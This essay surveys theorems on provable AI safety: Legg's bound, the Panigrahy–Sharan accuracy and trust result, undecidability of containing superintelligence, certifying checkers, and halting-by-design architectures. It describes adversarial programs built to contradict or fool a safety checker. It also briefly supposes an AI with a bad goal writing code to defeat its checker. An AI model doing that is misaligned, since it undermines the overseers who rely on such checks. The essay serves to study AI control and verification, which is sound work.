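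Legg also had practical objections that do not depend on any theorem. In a 2009 blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he described the Singularity Institute's plan for a provably correct system as a bet on one "highly constrained horse". He thought the plan would almost certainly fail, and that the institute should instead fund several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, apparently Legg, argued that people who try to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. The commenter also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Someone replied that there is no point in moving faster without knowing that the plan leads to a good outcome. Both sides of this dispute about time and risk could accept that a safety proof is possible.

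### Proving safety without proving power

Legg's method does not produce a contradiction when applied to safety. If the same search through the proofs of *F* looks for "*p* never destroys a signed contract" instead of "*p* is in *P*ₙ", it may quickly find a proof and output a short program, such as one that does nothing. Legg gets his contradiction only because every program with the power he describes is complex, whereas a safe program can be very simple.

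For *n* > *m*, the theorem does rule out a proof that *p* is both safe and in *P*ₙ, because that would also prove that *p* is in *P*ₙ. In a May 2016 comment on Nintil's essay, a reader called jsevillamol took this to be the main argument and replied that it leaves out proofs that assume an AI is powerful and then prove that it is safe.

A program can have a provable property even when its power can't be proved. We can change any predictor *q* so that it always guesses 0 until it has seen a thousand symbols, and then behaves exactly like *q*. The new predictor provably guesses 0 on every shorter string. But it learns exactly the same sequences as *q*, because learning depends only on what happens in the long run. So if *q* is in *P*ₙ for some *n* far above *m*, the new predictor is too. This property is useless for safety, but making it provable did not reduce the predictor's power.

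A more useful property can be proved the same way. Let *q* be any program that predicts which files a company's staff will open again. A short control program deletes a file only if *q* predicts that nobody will open it and the log shows an identical copy elsewhere in the archive. One can prove that, for every *q*, the whole system deletes only files with a logged copy. The axioms must include the assumption that *q* has no other access to the disks, but they don't need to describe how *q* works. The proof is the same length whether *q* predicts at random or belongs to *P*ₙ for *n* = 1,000,000. If *q* never returns a prediction, the system deletes nothing, and the property still holds.

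The company can test how good *q* is on old archives. Requiring a logged copy may reduce performance, but Legg's theorem does not concern that loss, and it does not limit how good a predictor the company may use. Only a developer who insists on a proof of power, rather than just a proof of safety, has to accept a predictor below the bound *m*.

jsevillamol stated the safety theorem as "if this AGI is powerful, then it is provably safe". Such a theorem could rely on a powerful AI foreseeing the harm and avoiding it, in which case the guarantee would not apply if the AI were weaker than everyone thought. A theorem that holds for every *q* would still apply.

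The same problem affects jsevillamol's main example, MIRI's work on agents with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. These agents provably cooperate with formally equivalent copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. jsevillamol hoped that friendliness in such idealised agents would almost certainly carry over to weaker, real ones, with some caveats. But a weaker agent may make mistakes that an ideal one cannot, so each result needs a new proof for limited agents, and he pointed to a MIRI paper that supplied one. Artir still saw a big gap between simple agents in simple games and a full AGI. His objection is fair, but it concerns how hard it is to state and prove friendliness, and Legg's theorem does not strengthen it.

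Interactive proofs also give a guarantee that does not depend on the abilities of the system it protects against. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover. For example, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two cards differ in colour. The verifier hides the cards, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the cards are identical, even the most intelligent prover can only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposes such methods for dealings between one generation of AGI and the next, and claims they can reduce the hazards to an acceptably low level. With these methods, the verifier still has to choose the right statement to ask about.

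Experiments are riskier when they have to support the safety claim itself. On a mailing list, the AI developer Michael Wilson described a hybrid theory of friendliness in which provable constraints would limit what an AGI could do, and a probabilistic calculation, possibly with experimental evidence, would show that it was likely to stay Friendly. He preferred a full proof if one was available because uncertainty compounds with each self-modification, which is much the same reason Yudkowsky gave. If the developers overestimate the probability of continued friendliness, they may lose control of the AGI.

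Safety can be separated from power only when the specification is a prohibition. A Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense must also steer the future towards outcomes that are good for people. Proving that an AI will do this in every environment up to some high level of complexity would probably require proving that it can learn to predict those environments, and Legg's theorem could then apply. Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan find a different conflict. They make accuracy itself the safety requirement and ask whether a system that people trust to be accurate can match human performance.

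## The theorem that an accurate and trusted system must fail where humans succeed

Legg's theorem limits what people can prove about a powerful predictor, while a theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) limits what an AI can answer. For every AI that never makes a false claim and that people rely on never to make one, there is a question that these people can settle with a short proof but the AI can't answer. A proof that an AI is accurate would be an excellent reason to rely on it, so the theorem seems to show that certifying an AI makes it less capable.

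In their setting, an AI system takes an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". It may make random choices. The theorem concerns the following properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain on any instance, but every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trusts a system if every member of the group assumes that it is accurate.
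- A system is human-level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A program that always abstains is accurate, and people can safely trust it, but it solves nothing. A coin toss counts as human-level on yes-or-no questions because it has an even chance of getting each one right, but it is not accurate. The definition of human-level allows a system to fail most of the time, but requires it to have some chance of success on every instance.

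A system's accuracy does not depend on whether people trust it. A system may be accurate even if nobody can establish that it is, and incomplete tests may lead people to trust a system that makes mistakes. The theorem applies whether people trust the system because of a proof, tests or something else.

In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Panigrahy and Sharan wrote "safe" where they now write "accurate", and "AGI" where they now write "human-level reasoning". The new words fit the definitions better, because the definition of accuracy doesn't mention harm. Their appendix still describes a system that gives badly calibrated answers as "not calibration safe".

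### A program that contradicts its own verifier

The main proof is about program verification, here deciding whether a program stops on every input. Suppose the archive company uses an AI system *A* to check maintenance scripts, because a script that never stops would lock the archive. For each script, *A* outputs "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know".

Assume for now that *A* makes no random choices and always finishes. Somebody writes a program *G* that contains a copy of *A* and does the following:

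1. Run *A* on the code of *G*.
2. If *A* outputs "always stops", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

A program can obtain its own code by a standard technique, so the first step is not circular. If *A* outputs "always stops", *G* loops forever, and if *A* outputs "does not always stop", *G* stops. Both answers are false, so an accurate *A* must output "don't know", after which *G* stops.

People who trust *A* can reason the same way. They assume that *A* is accurate, conclude that it will not output "always stops", and so have a proof that *G* always stops. *A* cannot give this correct answer.

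A more careful construction covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever. It uses traces, which are complete step-by-step records of single runs of *A*. The new program, *G*\*, takes a program *P* and a supposed trace *T* as input. It checks whether *T* is a valid record of *A* examining *P* and concluding "always stops". If not, *G*\* stops. Otherwise, it runs *P* on the input (*P*, *T*) and puts "Not" in front of *P*'s output.

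If *A* is accurate, *G*\* stops on every input. Checking a finite record takes finite time. If the record is valid and concludes that *P* always stops, then *P* does always stop, so running it takes finite time too.

Suppose that some run of an accurate *A* ended with the verdict that *G*\* always stops, and let *T* be the trace of that run. When *G*\* receives the input (*G*\*, *T*), the trace passes the check, so *G*\* runs *G*\* on (*G*\*, *T*), which is the same computation, and puts "Not" in front of the result. Since *A* is accurate, this computation stops with some output. The output would have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible for a finite text. So no such run exists, and the probability that *A* gives the correct answer is zero.

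Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for any *A*, but it needs the assumption that *A* is accurate. An inaccurate *A* could output "always stops" for *G*\*. The program would then call itself forever and output nothing, which is not a contradiction. This does not affect the theorem, which is only about accurate systems.

### Planning, large graphs and harmful programs

The same idea works for planning, the task of finding moves that lead from a start state to a goal or proving that there are none. Any run of a program can be treated as a planning problem in which the states are the possible contents of the computer's memory, each move is one step of the program, and the goal is a state in which the program has stopped. Take a program that runs *A* on the question of whether this same program ever stops. It stops if *A* outputs "does not stop", and otherwise loops forever. An accurate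 *A* can give neither definite answer, so the program never stops and the planning problem has no solution. People who trust *A* can prove this in a few lines. If *A* always finishes, there is also a planning problem that people can prove has a solution but *A* cannot.

For graph reachability, the theorem gives a time limit instead of an absolute barrier. The task is to decide whether a network contains a path from one point to another. Even an enormous network can have a short description, because a small program can compute each point's neighbours as needed. Since the network is finite, a search will eventually settle the question.

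Panigrahy and Sharan use a program *B* that runs *A* on the question of whether *B* stops within *T* steps. If *A* outputs "no", *B* stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If *A* outputs "no" after *t* steps, *B* stops after *t* + *c* steps, where *c* is a small constant for the extra work, so the "no" is false if *t* + *c* is less than *T*. A "yes" is also false, because *B* then loops forever. So an accurate *A* that runs for less than about *T* steps has to output "don't know".

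People who trust *A* can prove that *B* does not stop within *T* steps, and the length of their proof does not grow with *T*, apart from the digits needed to write *T* down. If *T* = 10¹⁸ and the machine performs a billion steps per second, *A* must run for about 32 years before it can give the correct answer, while the people's proof is still only a few lines long.

The extension closest to safety concerns whether a program is harmful instead of whether it stops. The user defines certain states as harmful, and *A* must decide whether a program ever enters one. In the archive, somebody could submit a script that runs *A* on the script's own code, deletes the last copy of a signed lease if *A* outputs "harmless", and otherwise does nothing. An accurate *A* cannot output "harmless", because the script would then delete the lease. People who trust *A* can therefore prove that the script is harmless.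 The argument requires that *A* always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself. Under similar conditions, it holds for every property covered by Rice's theorem.

### Systems that may be wrong some of the time

Never making a false claim is a demanding standard, so the paper also considers systems whose answers need only be about as reliable as their frequency suggests. *A* is called calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" for a given program with probability *p* above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of *p*, and likewise for "does not halt".

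The program that defeats such a system runs *A* on the program's own code repeatedly and compares how often *A* outputs "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. It uses a statistical method that keeps sampling until it determines which rate is higher, and that errs at most 1 per cent of the time when the rates differ. The program loops forever if the method finds that "halts" is more frequent than heads, and stops if it finds the opposite. When the rates are equal, the method usually samples forever.

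| Probability *p* that *A* outputs "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Halting probability that calibration requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| above 0 but below 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | no requirement |

Only the last row is consistent, so a calibrated *A* never outputs "halts" for a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

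Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that *A* abstains with probability 1, which is slightly more than their proof shows. Under their definition, *A* can also output "does not halt" for this program up to about a quarter of the time, because the true probability of not halting is close to zero and the tolerance is 0.25. *A* still fails, because it never gives the right answer.

A more important limitation is that the paper's definition of calibration applies to each program separately. In the ordinary sense, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, even if she is badly wrong about a particular day. The theorem does not apply to an AI that is calibrated only in this ordinary sense over millions of programs, because it could give a wrong answer about one specially constructed program without noticeably affecting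 its record.

### Who can solve the instance

People succeed where *A* fails because they assume that *A* is accurate, a premise *A* doesn't have. If that assumption is false, their proof about *G* doesn't hold. If they trust *A* because it passed ten thousand tests, their conclusion about *G* is no more certain than the generalisation from those tests. People may rely on an unproved assumption, but *A* fails the definition of accuracy if it has any chance of making a false claim.

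For some systems, the proof doesn't need the premise of accuracy. Suppose *A* makes no random choices and always finishes, for example because it has a time limit. Anyone can run *A* on *G* and see it output "don't know". *G* runs the same calculation and gets the same result, so *G* will stop. The observer has then proved the answer without assuming anything about *A*'s accuracy on other programs. The proof uses *A*'s final output, which the observer has but *A* doesn't have while it is still running.

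Another machine can use either piece of information. Let *A*′ be a copy of *A* with one addition: if the program under examination is *G*, output "always stops". If *A* is accurate, *A*′ is accurate too, and it solves the instance that *A* could not. Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this reply and point out that one can construct from *A*′ a new program that *A*′ cannot solve. They are right, and the same is true after any number of additions. But no single instance is unsolvable for every accurate system.

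An accurate system can solve any finite list of instances that people have already solved. It stores the correct answers in a table and abstains on everything else. People who have a proof for every entry have good grounds for trusting the system. The theorem proves that each accurate and trusted system has some instance it cannot solve, but it does not prove that there is an instance, or even a useful kind of work, that no such system can handle.

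Giving *A* the premise that it is accurate does not work, because *A* could then reproduce the people's proof and output "always stops" for *G*. *G* would then loop forever, and *A* would no longer be accurate. A system can safely rely on the accuracy of another system that is in fact accurate, but relying without restriction on its own accuracy can make it wrong. Löb's theorem is the general result behind this difficulty, and it causes more serious trouble for an AI that tries to build a successor that reasons as it does.

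Humans are in the same position when a program refers to them. For example, a program could email a mathematician to ask whether the program will stop, then loop forever if she replies "yes" and stop after a week otherwise. If she never says anything false, she can reply neither "yes" nor "no", because either answer would be false. Her colleagues, who trust her, can therefore prove that the program will stop. She can also work this out privately, but sending the program the correct answer would make it false, so she is not human-level either by the standard that the theorem sets for *A*.

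### What the system loses

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case, and that a system that fails on their instances could still solve a vast number of other interesting ones. They compare their work to that of Gödel and Turing, who also used special cases to identify barriers. They defend their definition of human-level reasoning with an analogy to chess. If most human players could provably solve certain positions fairly easily, and a proposed human-level system struggled with them, the system would arguably lack some part of human cognition.

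The chess analogy is imperfect because the difficulty of an ordinary position doesn't depend on which program analyzes it. *G* is hard for *A* in particular because it contains *A*'s code and does the opposite of what *A* predicts. A different system would have no special difficulty with *G*, so *A*'s failure on it is weak evidence about how well *A* can analyze programs in general.

*G* is also useless as a program. If *A* is accurate, *G* does some calculations and stops, which a one-line program could do faster. The script that could delete a lease is also unnecessary, even if its author makes it more attractive by having it merge duplicate files when *A* does not output "harmless". *A* still can't certify that script, but the author can remove the call to *A* and submit only the part that merges duplicates. *A* may well be able to certify this shorter script, which does the same useful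 work.

An honest author has little reason to write a program that contradicts its own checker, but an attacker might submit one to make the checker approve something harmful. Abstaining is then the right response, because the company loses only the attacker's script.

The authors suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the AI may not be implausible once AI systems have general-purpose abilities. That seems right, since a company may well use an AI to examine software that also consults that AI. But a program can consult *A* without doing the opposite of what *A* outputs. For example, if a script uses *A* only to name folders, *A* may be able to prove that the script is harmless whatever the names are. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a useful program would depend on *A* in a way that prevents a verdict.

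Self-improvement is the most natural source of such programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models it as a loop in which a gate accepts or rejects each proposed update. If a proposal can depend on the gate's decision, no computable gate that always reaches a decision is both sound and complete, even with a perfect specification of what counts as an improvement. But designers can recover the guarantees in a bounded setting. Gumbau Mezquita concludes much more broadly that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem does not imply this, since it proves that there is one unanswerable instance for each system but does not establish how many updates a system could certify.

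### The comparison with Lucas and Penrose

The claim that people can solve something a machine cannot resembles a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. Lucas argued that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a formula that the system cannot prove but "which we can see to be true". If a machine's reasoning amounts to such a system, he concluded, a human mathematician can always recognise a truth that the machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument.

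Gödel's theorem shows that the formula is true if the system is consistent, so someone who doesn't know whether the system is consistent doesn't know whether the formula is true. For a system complicated enough to describe everything a human mathematician can do, it isn't clear that anyone would know whether it is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan give a closely related point as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose, which is that humans cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. They trace the objections back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence.

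Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem avoids the objection by making the doubtful step an explicit assumption. Lucas and Penrose needed people to know that the machine was consistent, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan only show what follows if people assume that it is accurate and it really is. They add that they are not trying to show that human reasoning differs from that of every AI or is superior, since humans also have limits and make errors. This makes the theorem much easier to defend than the Lucas–Penrose argument, but also less striking, because a second machine given the same premise would have the same advantage as a human.

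*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against Lucas and Penrose, observes that the Gödelian argument implicitly arranges languages in levels. Similarly, a question about *A* that *A* cannot answer from within may be easy one level up, for a human or for *A*′, though each of them can meet a question like this about itself.

### From accuracy to friendliness

An AI that never makes a false claim can still do great harm. Asked for a plan to destroy every signed contract in the archive, an accurate planner may supply one that works. An AI can also be wrong about *G* without harming anyone. If a clean-up agent wrongly believes that *G* loops forever and therefore refuses to run it, every contract is protected, so an action guarantee would allow the mistake.

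The theorem about harmful programs assumes that *A* never enters a harmful state, so the system that fails is already safe in its own behaviour. It fails because it cannot recognise that a certain other program is harmless. This matters for a checker, which has to judge programs written by others, but an AI can be friendly without being able to judge every program that people can. The paper describes accuracy as related to safety only in some situations, and notes that specifying safety for complex tasks brings further difficulties.

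The argument is stronger when the system's accuracy has been proved. Let *F* be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and suppose that *F* proves that *A* is accurate. Besides this premise, the proof that *G*\* always stops uses only elementary reasoning, so *F* also proves that *G*\* always stops. But *A* can never output this fact, so *A* must miss at least one fact about programs that *F* can prove. This version needs no unproved assumption about *A*, although it still requires trusting *F*.

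This limit on certified systems is real, but it can be very small. Suppose *A* searches through all proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic and outputs "always stops" when it finds a proof that the given program always stops. If these axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that *A* is accurate. If they could, *A* would find the proof about *G*\* and contradict itself. But the stronger axioms of standard set theory do prove that *A* is accurate. So people can certify a system that, given unlimited time, will find every proof of this kind that ordinary arithmetic allows. The system misses some facts that set theory can prove, including the one about *G*\*.

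The theorem therefore establishes that "provably friendly means weak at some tasks" only if "friendly" means never making a false claim and "weak" means failing on at least one instance that someone else can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow all their properties at once and still be useful in many applications. To reach the stronger conclusion that a friendly AI must be bad at work people need done, someone would have to show that the instances it must refuse include useful ones that have no certifiable substitute.

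## Which safe programs a checker can accept

A program that contradicts its own checker does no useful work, so a company loses little by rejecting it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue for a broader claim, that no algorithm can check a superintelligent AI for harm.

They consider a checker called Harm, which would take any program *R* and any input *D* and decide whether running *R* on *D* harms humans. Suppose such a checker exists. Take an arbitrary program *T* and an input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

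1. Run *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms humans.

The first step harms nobody, because *T* is isolated. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if *T* stops on *I*, so it harms humans exactly when *T* stops. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore show whether *T* stops on *I*. Turing proved that no procedure can answer this question for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

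A checker for one particular AI would not have to handle every program. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligent program can simulate every other program, and that its language includes at least one action that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it. The Max Planck Society's press text on the result has the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. This goes well beyond the result, since people control many machines without an algorithm that can judge every program.

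### Arbitrary programs and chosen designs

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response traces the core of the argument to Rice and makes the same point Yudkowsky had made about chips, that designers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also verified some complicated software, including an operating system. Even *On Controllability of AI*, which describes powerful AI systems as impossible to contain, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

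The assumption about simulation is meant to close this gap. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that such an AI could still solve the problems people care about. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

Another problem with the assumption is that an AI can run arbitrary programs without being able to act on all their results. Suppose the archive AI may run any script on a separate machine that has no access to the disks. It can delete a file from the disks only through a fixed routine that first finds an identical copy. This AI can simulate any program, yet a short proof shows that it never deletes the last copy of a contract, as long as nothing else changes the files. The proof about HaltHarm also relies on isolation, since it assumes that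 running *T* harms nobody.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The language is not a serious obstacle, because we can prove a particular program correct even if the language also allows unpredictable ones. The complexity of the world is a better objection, but it applies to the world model in an outcome guarantee, and the halting problem does not strengthen it.

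They also conclude that anyone who must decide whether a machine is harmful has to accept a small but nonzero error rate. This is true for an algorithm that must give a verdict on every program, but a sound checker that may abstain can avoid errors by doing so when it can't prove an answer.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that whether a machine leaks classified information can depend on how the machine computes its results as well as on the results themselves. Rice's theorem would then not cover containment, although the paper still expects containment to be undecidable. Harm is still impossible, because the argument about HaltHarm doesn't use Rice's theorem.

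CSER's reply refutes only the claim of impossibility in principle. CSER acknowledges that a complex program can still have consequences that nobody manages to predict in practice.

### What a certificate can establish

Someone who has to judge other people's programs can't rely on choosing an understandable design. A company that lets an AI assistant write its maintenance scripts is in this position. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a checker can achieve if it can read each script and has no time limit, but must back its verdicts with certificates.

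If a script breaks the rule that it must never delete a protected file, the violation is easy to certify. The certificate is the number of steps after which the script deletes such a file, and the checker confirms this by running the script in isolation for that many steps.

Many safe scripts have certificates too. For example, a script is safe if it contains no delete instruction and has no other way to remove a file. But no sound checker has a certificate for every safe script. A script could simulate *T* on *I* and delete a protected file if the simulation stops. That script is safe exactly when *T* never stops on *I*. If every safe script had a certificate, one could run *T* on *I* and search for a certificate at the same time. Either *T* would stop or the search would succeed, and this would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

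Pérez-Acle gives the example of a script that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and deletes a protected file if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, though searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no counterexample. A certificate that the script is safe would prove the conjecture. The script is only a few lines long, but nobody would write it to free disk space. CSER says more generally that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

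Other rules are harder still, because neither obeying nor breaking them has a certificate in every case. One such rule is that a script's published report must be the same whichever of two secret values the script receives. If the two reports agree so far, they may differ later. If one report has stopped growing while the other continues, the run producing the shorter report may only be slow. Another such rule is that a script must eventually answer every request.

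Pérez-Acle proves that, for rules about visible behaviour, certificates can cover all the programs in a category only if a finite record of events is enough to establish permanently that a program belongs to it. He therefore advises people who write such rules to require something the program visibly does. For example, a rule could require a script to make a full backup before its first deletion, because a record of the backup shows that the script has complied, whatever it does next. However, the script could then delete both the files and the backup without breaking the rule.

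### The program that a checker misses

The halting problem shows that every sound checker misses some safe programs. It misses infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, they could be added to its code as exceptions. Pérez-Acle also constructs one of the missed programs and determines its length.

Let *V* be a sound checker whose code is *n* bits long. The program *q* contains a copy of *V* and can obtain its own code. It does the following:

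1. Go through all possible certificates, one after another.
2. Run *V* on *q* and each certificate.
3. If *V* accepts, delete a protected file.

If some certificate made *V* accept *q*, then *q* would find the certificate and delete the file, and *V* would have accepted an unsafe program. This cannot happen, because *V* is sound. Therefore *q* searches forever and never deletes anything, so it is safe, but no certificate makes *V* accept it. The code of *q* consists of *V* and a fixed amount of extra text, so its length is *n* bits plus a constant.

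Pérez-Acle wrote a version of this program for each of four simple sound checkers, one of which accepts only programs whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra text was 938 to 949 characters long. None of the checkers accepted its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

Like the programs in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, *q* has no use except to defeat one checker. The result puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest safe program that a checker misses. If the checker fits on one page, it misses a safe program that fits on a page or two. The result does not establish how many short safe programs the checker misses, or whether anyone would want to run them.

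### Time limits and finite computers

A time limit makes the problem decidable. If the rule is that a script must not delete any protected file in its first *T* steps, a checker can run the script in isolation for *T* steps and see whether it deletes one.

However, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this, for the same reason that Panigrahy and Sharan's time limit holds for large graphs. Pérez-Acle's program runs the checker on its own code, deletes a protected file if the verdict is "safe", and stops without deleting it if the verdict is "unsafe", so the checker needs *T* steps, up to a constant factor, to be right about the program.

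He tested the construction on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated each program up to the full limit was right every time, and took *T* + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong about their own adversaries at every limit. They included one that simulated half the allowed steps, one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, and one that tossed a coin.

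Not all these errors are dangerous. An error lets a deletion through only when the checker accepts its adversary. The checker that looks for the forbidden operation finds it in its adversary and rejects the program, which then does nothing, so the company has refused a script that was harmless and useless.

A company with a time limit can run each script in a sandbox and block a forbidden operation when the script attempts it. By Pérez-Acle's theorem, no pre-check that is right about every script can be more than a constant factor faster than this in the worst case. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can be much faster if it is allowed to leave some scripts undecided.

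A common reply to undecidability results is that real computers are finite. A machine with *m* bits of memory, including its position in the program, has 2^*m* possible states. If a deterministic program without outside input runs for 2^*m* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself from then on, so anyone who has watched it for that long has seen everything it will ever do.

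The reply is correct but doesn't make checking practical. A machine with only 64 bits of memory has 2⁶⁴ possible states, and stepping through them all at a billion steps per second would take about 585 years. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, using a million bits, which give 2^1,000,000 states. They suggest that designers aim for limits on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps, but even that many would take a million machines running at a billion steps per second each about 38 years.

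Pérez-Acle shows that any always-correct checker for programs with *m* bits of memory, however clever its method, must take on the order of 2^*m* steps on some program whose code is only about *m* bits long. The checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

### Accepting every program the company needs

None of these results prevents a checker from accepting all the programs that somebody needs. Let *P* be the set of safe programs, *O* the set of programs that the checker must accept, and *A* the set it does accept. Pérez-Acle's requirement is

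*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The first inclusion means that the checker accepts every required program, and the second means that it accepts no unsafe programs. It may accept or reject safe programs outside *O*.

Suppose the archive company needs scripts that delete duplicate files from various folders on various schedules. It writes one deletion routine, proves that the routine deletes a file only if an identical copy remains, and accepts any script that can delete files only by calling this routine. The checker only has to examine the script's text. It accepts every script in *O*, along with infinitely many others, and rejects the Goldbach script at once because that script deletes a file directly. It also rejects many safe scripts, none of which the company needed.

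Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always reaches a verdict can meet the requirement exactly when some decidable set lies between *O* and *P*. If the checker may search forever for a certificate, it is enough that every member of some set between *O* and *P* has one. When the checker must accept every safe program, so that *O* = *P*, the first result matches an earlier one by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider about which policies static analysis can enforce.

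Making some programs optional doesn't always help. For example, a hosting company might promise to run every safe program from its paying customers but remain free to refuse anything from other users. *O* is then smaller than *P*, but the checker must still accept exactly the safe programs from paying customers, which is impossible under the rule about protected files.

The capability lost by requiring certification therefore depends on *O*. Undecidability causes no loss if the useful programs all have a recognisable form, but the loss may be large if their safety depends on facts nobody can prove. A company cannot use the theorem to determine which case describes its own work.

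Pérez-Acle gives the eBPF verifier as an example of a checker in everyday use. eBPF lets users add small programs to a running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could do serious damage. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe. Suppose a program reads entry *i* of a table with 100 entries. Its author knows that *i* is always below 100, but the verifier can't prove this, so it rejects the program. She can add a test that skips the read unless *i* lies within the table. The new version does the same work with one additional test, and the verifier can prove it safe.

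With proof-carrying code, a program's author must find a proof that the program is safe and send it with the program. The recipient only checks the proof, and so can accept programs whose safety depends on an argument that no automatic analyser would have found. This means *A* can be larger, but it still leaves out infinitely many safe programs, including the program *q* built from the recipient's proof checker.

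### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues observed in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none of them is a troublesome case. They doubted that people could be as confident about a superintelligence. Pérez-Acle ran simulations to measure how often the trouble arises in programs that nobody designed to cause it.

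One experiment covered every deterministic machine with three, four or five states. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 are safe, meaning that they never perform the forbidden operation. A crude checker accepts a machine only if the operation appears nowhere in it, so it never accepts an unsafe one. It accepts 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. It rejects a safe machine if the operation appears in a state the machine never enters, and larger machines have more states where this can happen.

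Pérez-Acle points out that these losses come from the crude rule, not from undecidability. For machines this small, a better checker can accept every safe one by following it from its starting state to determine whether it ever reaches the operation.

For the other main experiment, he generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and accepted it if it had not yet performed the forbidden operation. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, this test wrongly accepted 30.2 per cent after 8 steps, 2.9 per cent after 16 steps, and 0.2 per cent after 32 steps. Across all lengths, it missed two unsafe programs after 64 steps and none after 128 steps or more.

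The experiment's design favours short tests. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behaviour his methods could not settle, and these could include programs that break the rule only after a very long time. A random list of instructions also rarely contains an elaborate delay, though a person can easily write one. His own example counts down from a number *d* and performs the forbidden operation at step 2*d* + 3, so with *d* = 1,000,000 it passes every test of up to two million steps. The Goldbach script also passed his tests of up to a million steps.

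Longer tests didn't remove every kind of error. For the rule that a report must not depend on a secret, tests of 64 steps or more still rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length. All the compliant programs that tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps rejected published the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two secrets, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

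The random programs suggest that undecidability rarely matters for code not designed to defeat the checker. They are weak evidence about an AI's code, which is not random and may be designed to defeat the checker if the AI has a bad goal. Pérez-Acle says that the simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave.

### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that designers should build the guarantee into the architecture. Designers would start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it. They could then build unlimited certified systems without a checker for arbitrary ones.

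They emphasise halting. A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes after a fixed amount of computation. If the input has *L* bits, one can in principle run the network on all 2^*L* inputs and test each output with a judge function, a program that returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for an input and an output, but even for a small image, 2^*L* is far too many inputs to test.

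Their more practical proposal is to run the judge function while the network is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts, such as "keep the file" in the archive. The complete system then provably never produces an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network has learned. The proof requires that the network and the judge always halt, and that an acceptable default exists for every input. Running the judge takes extra computation, and the system loses any useful outputs that the default replaces.

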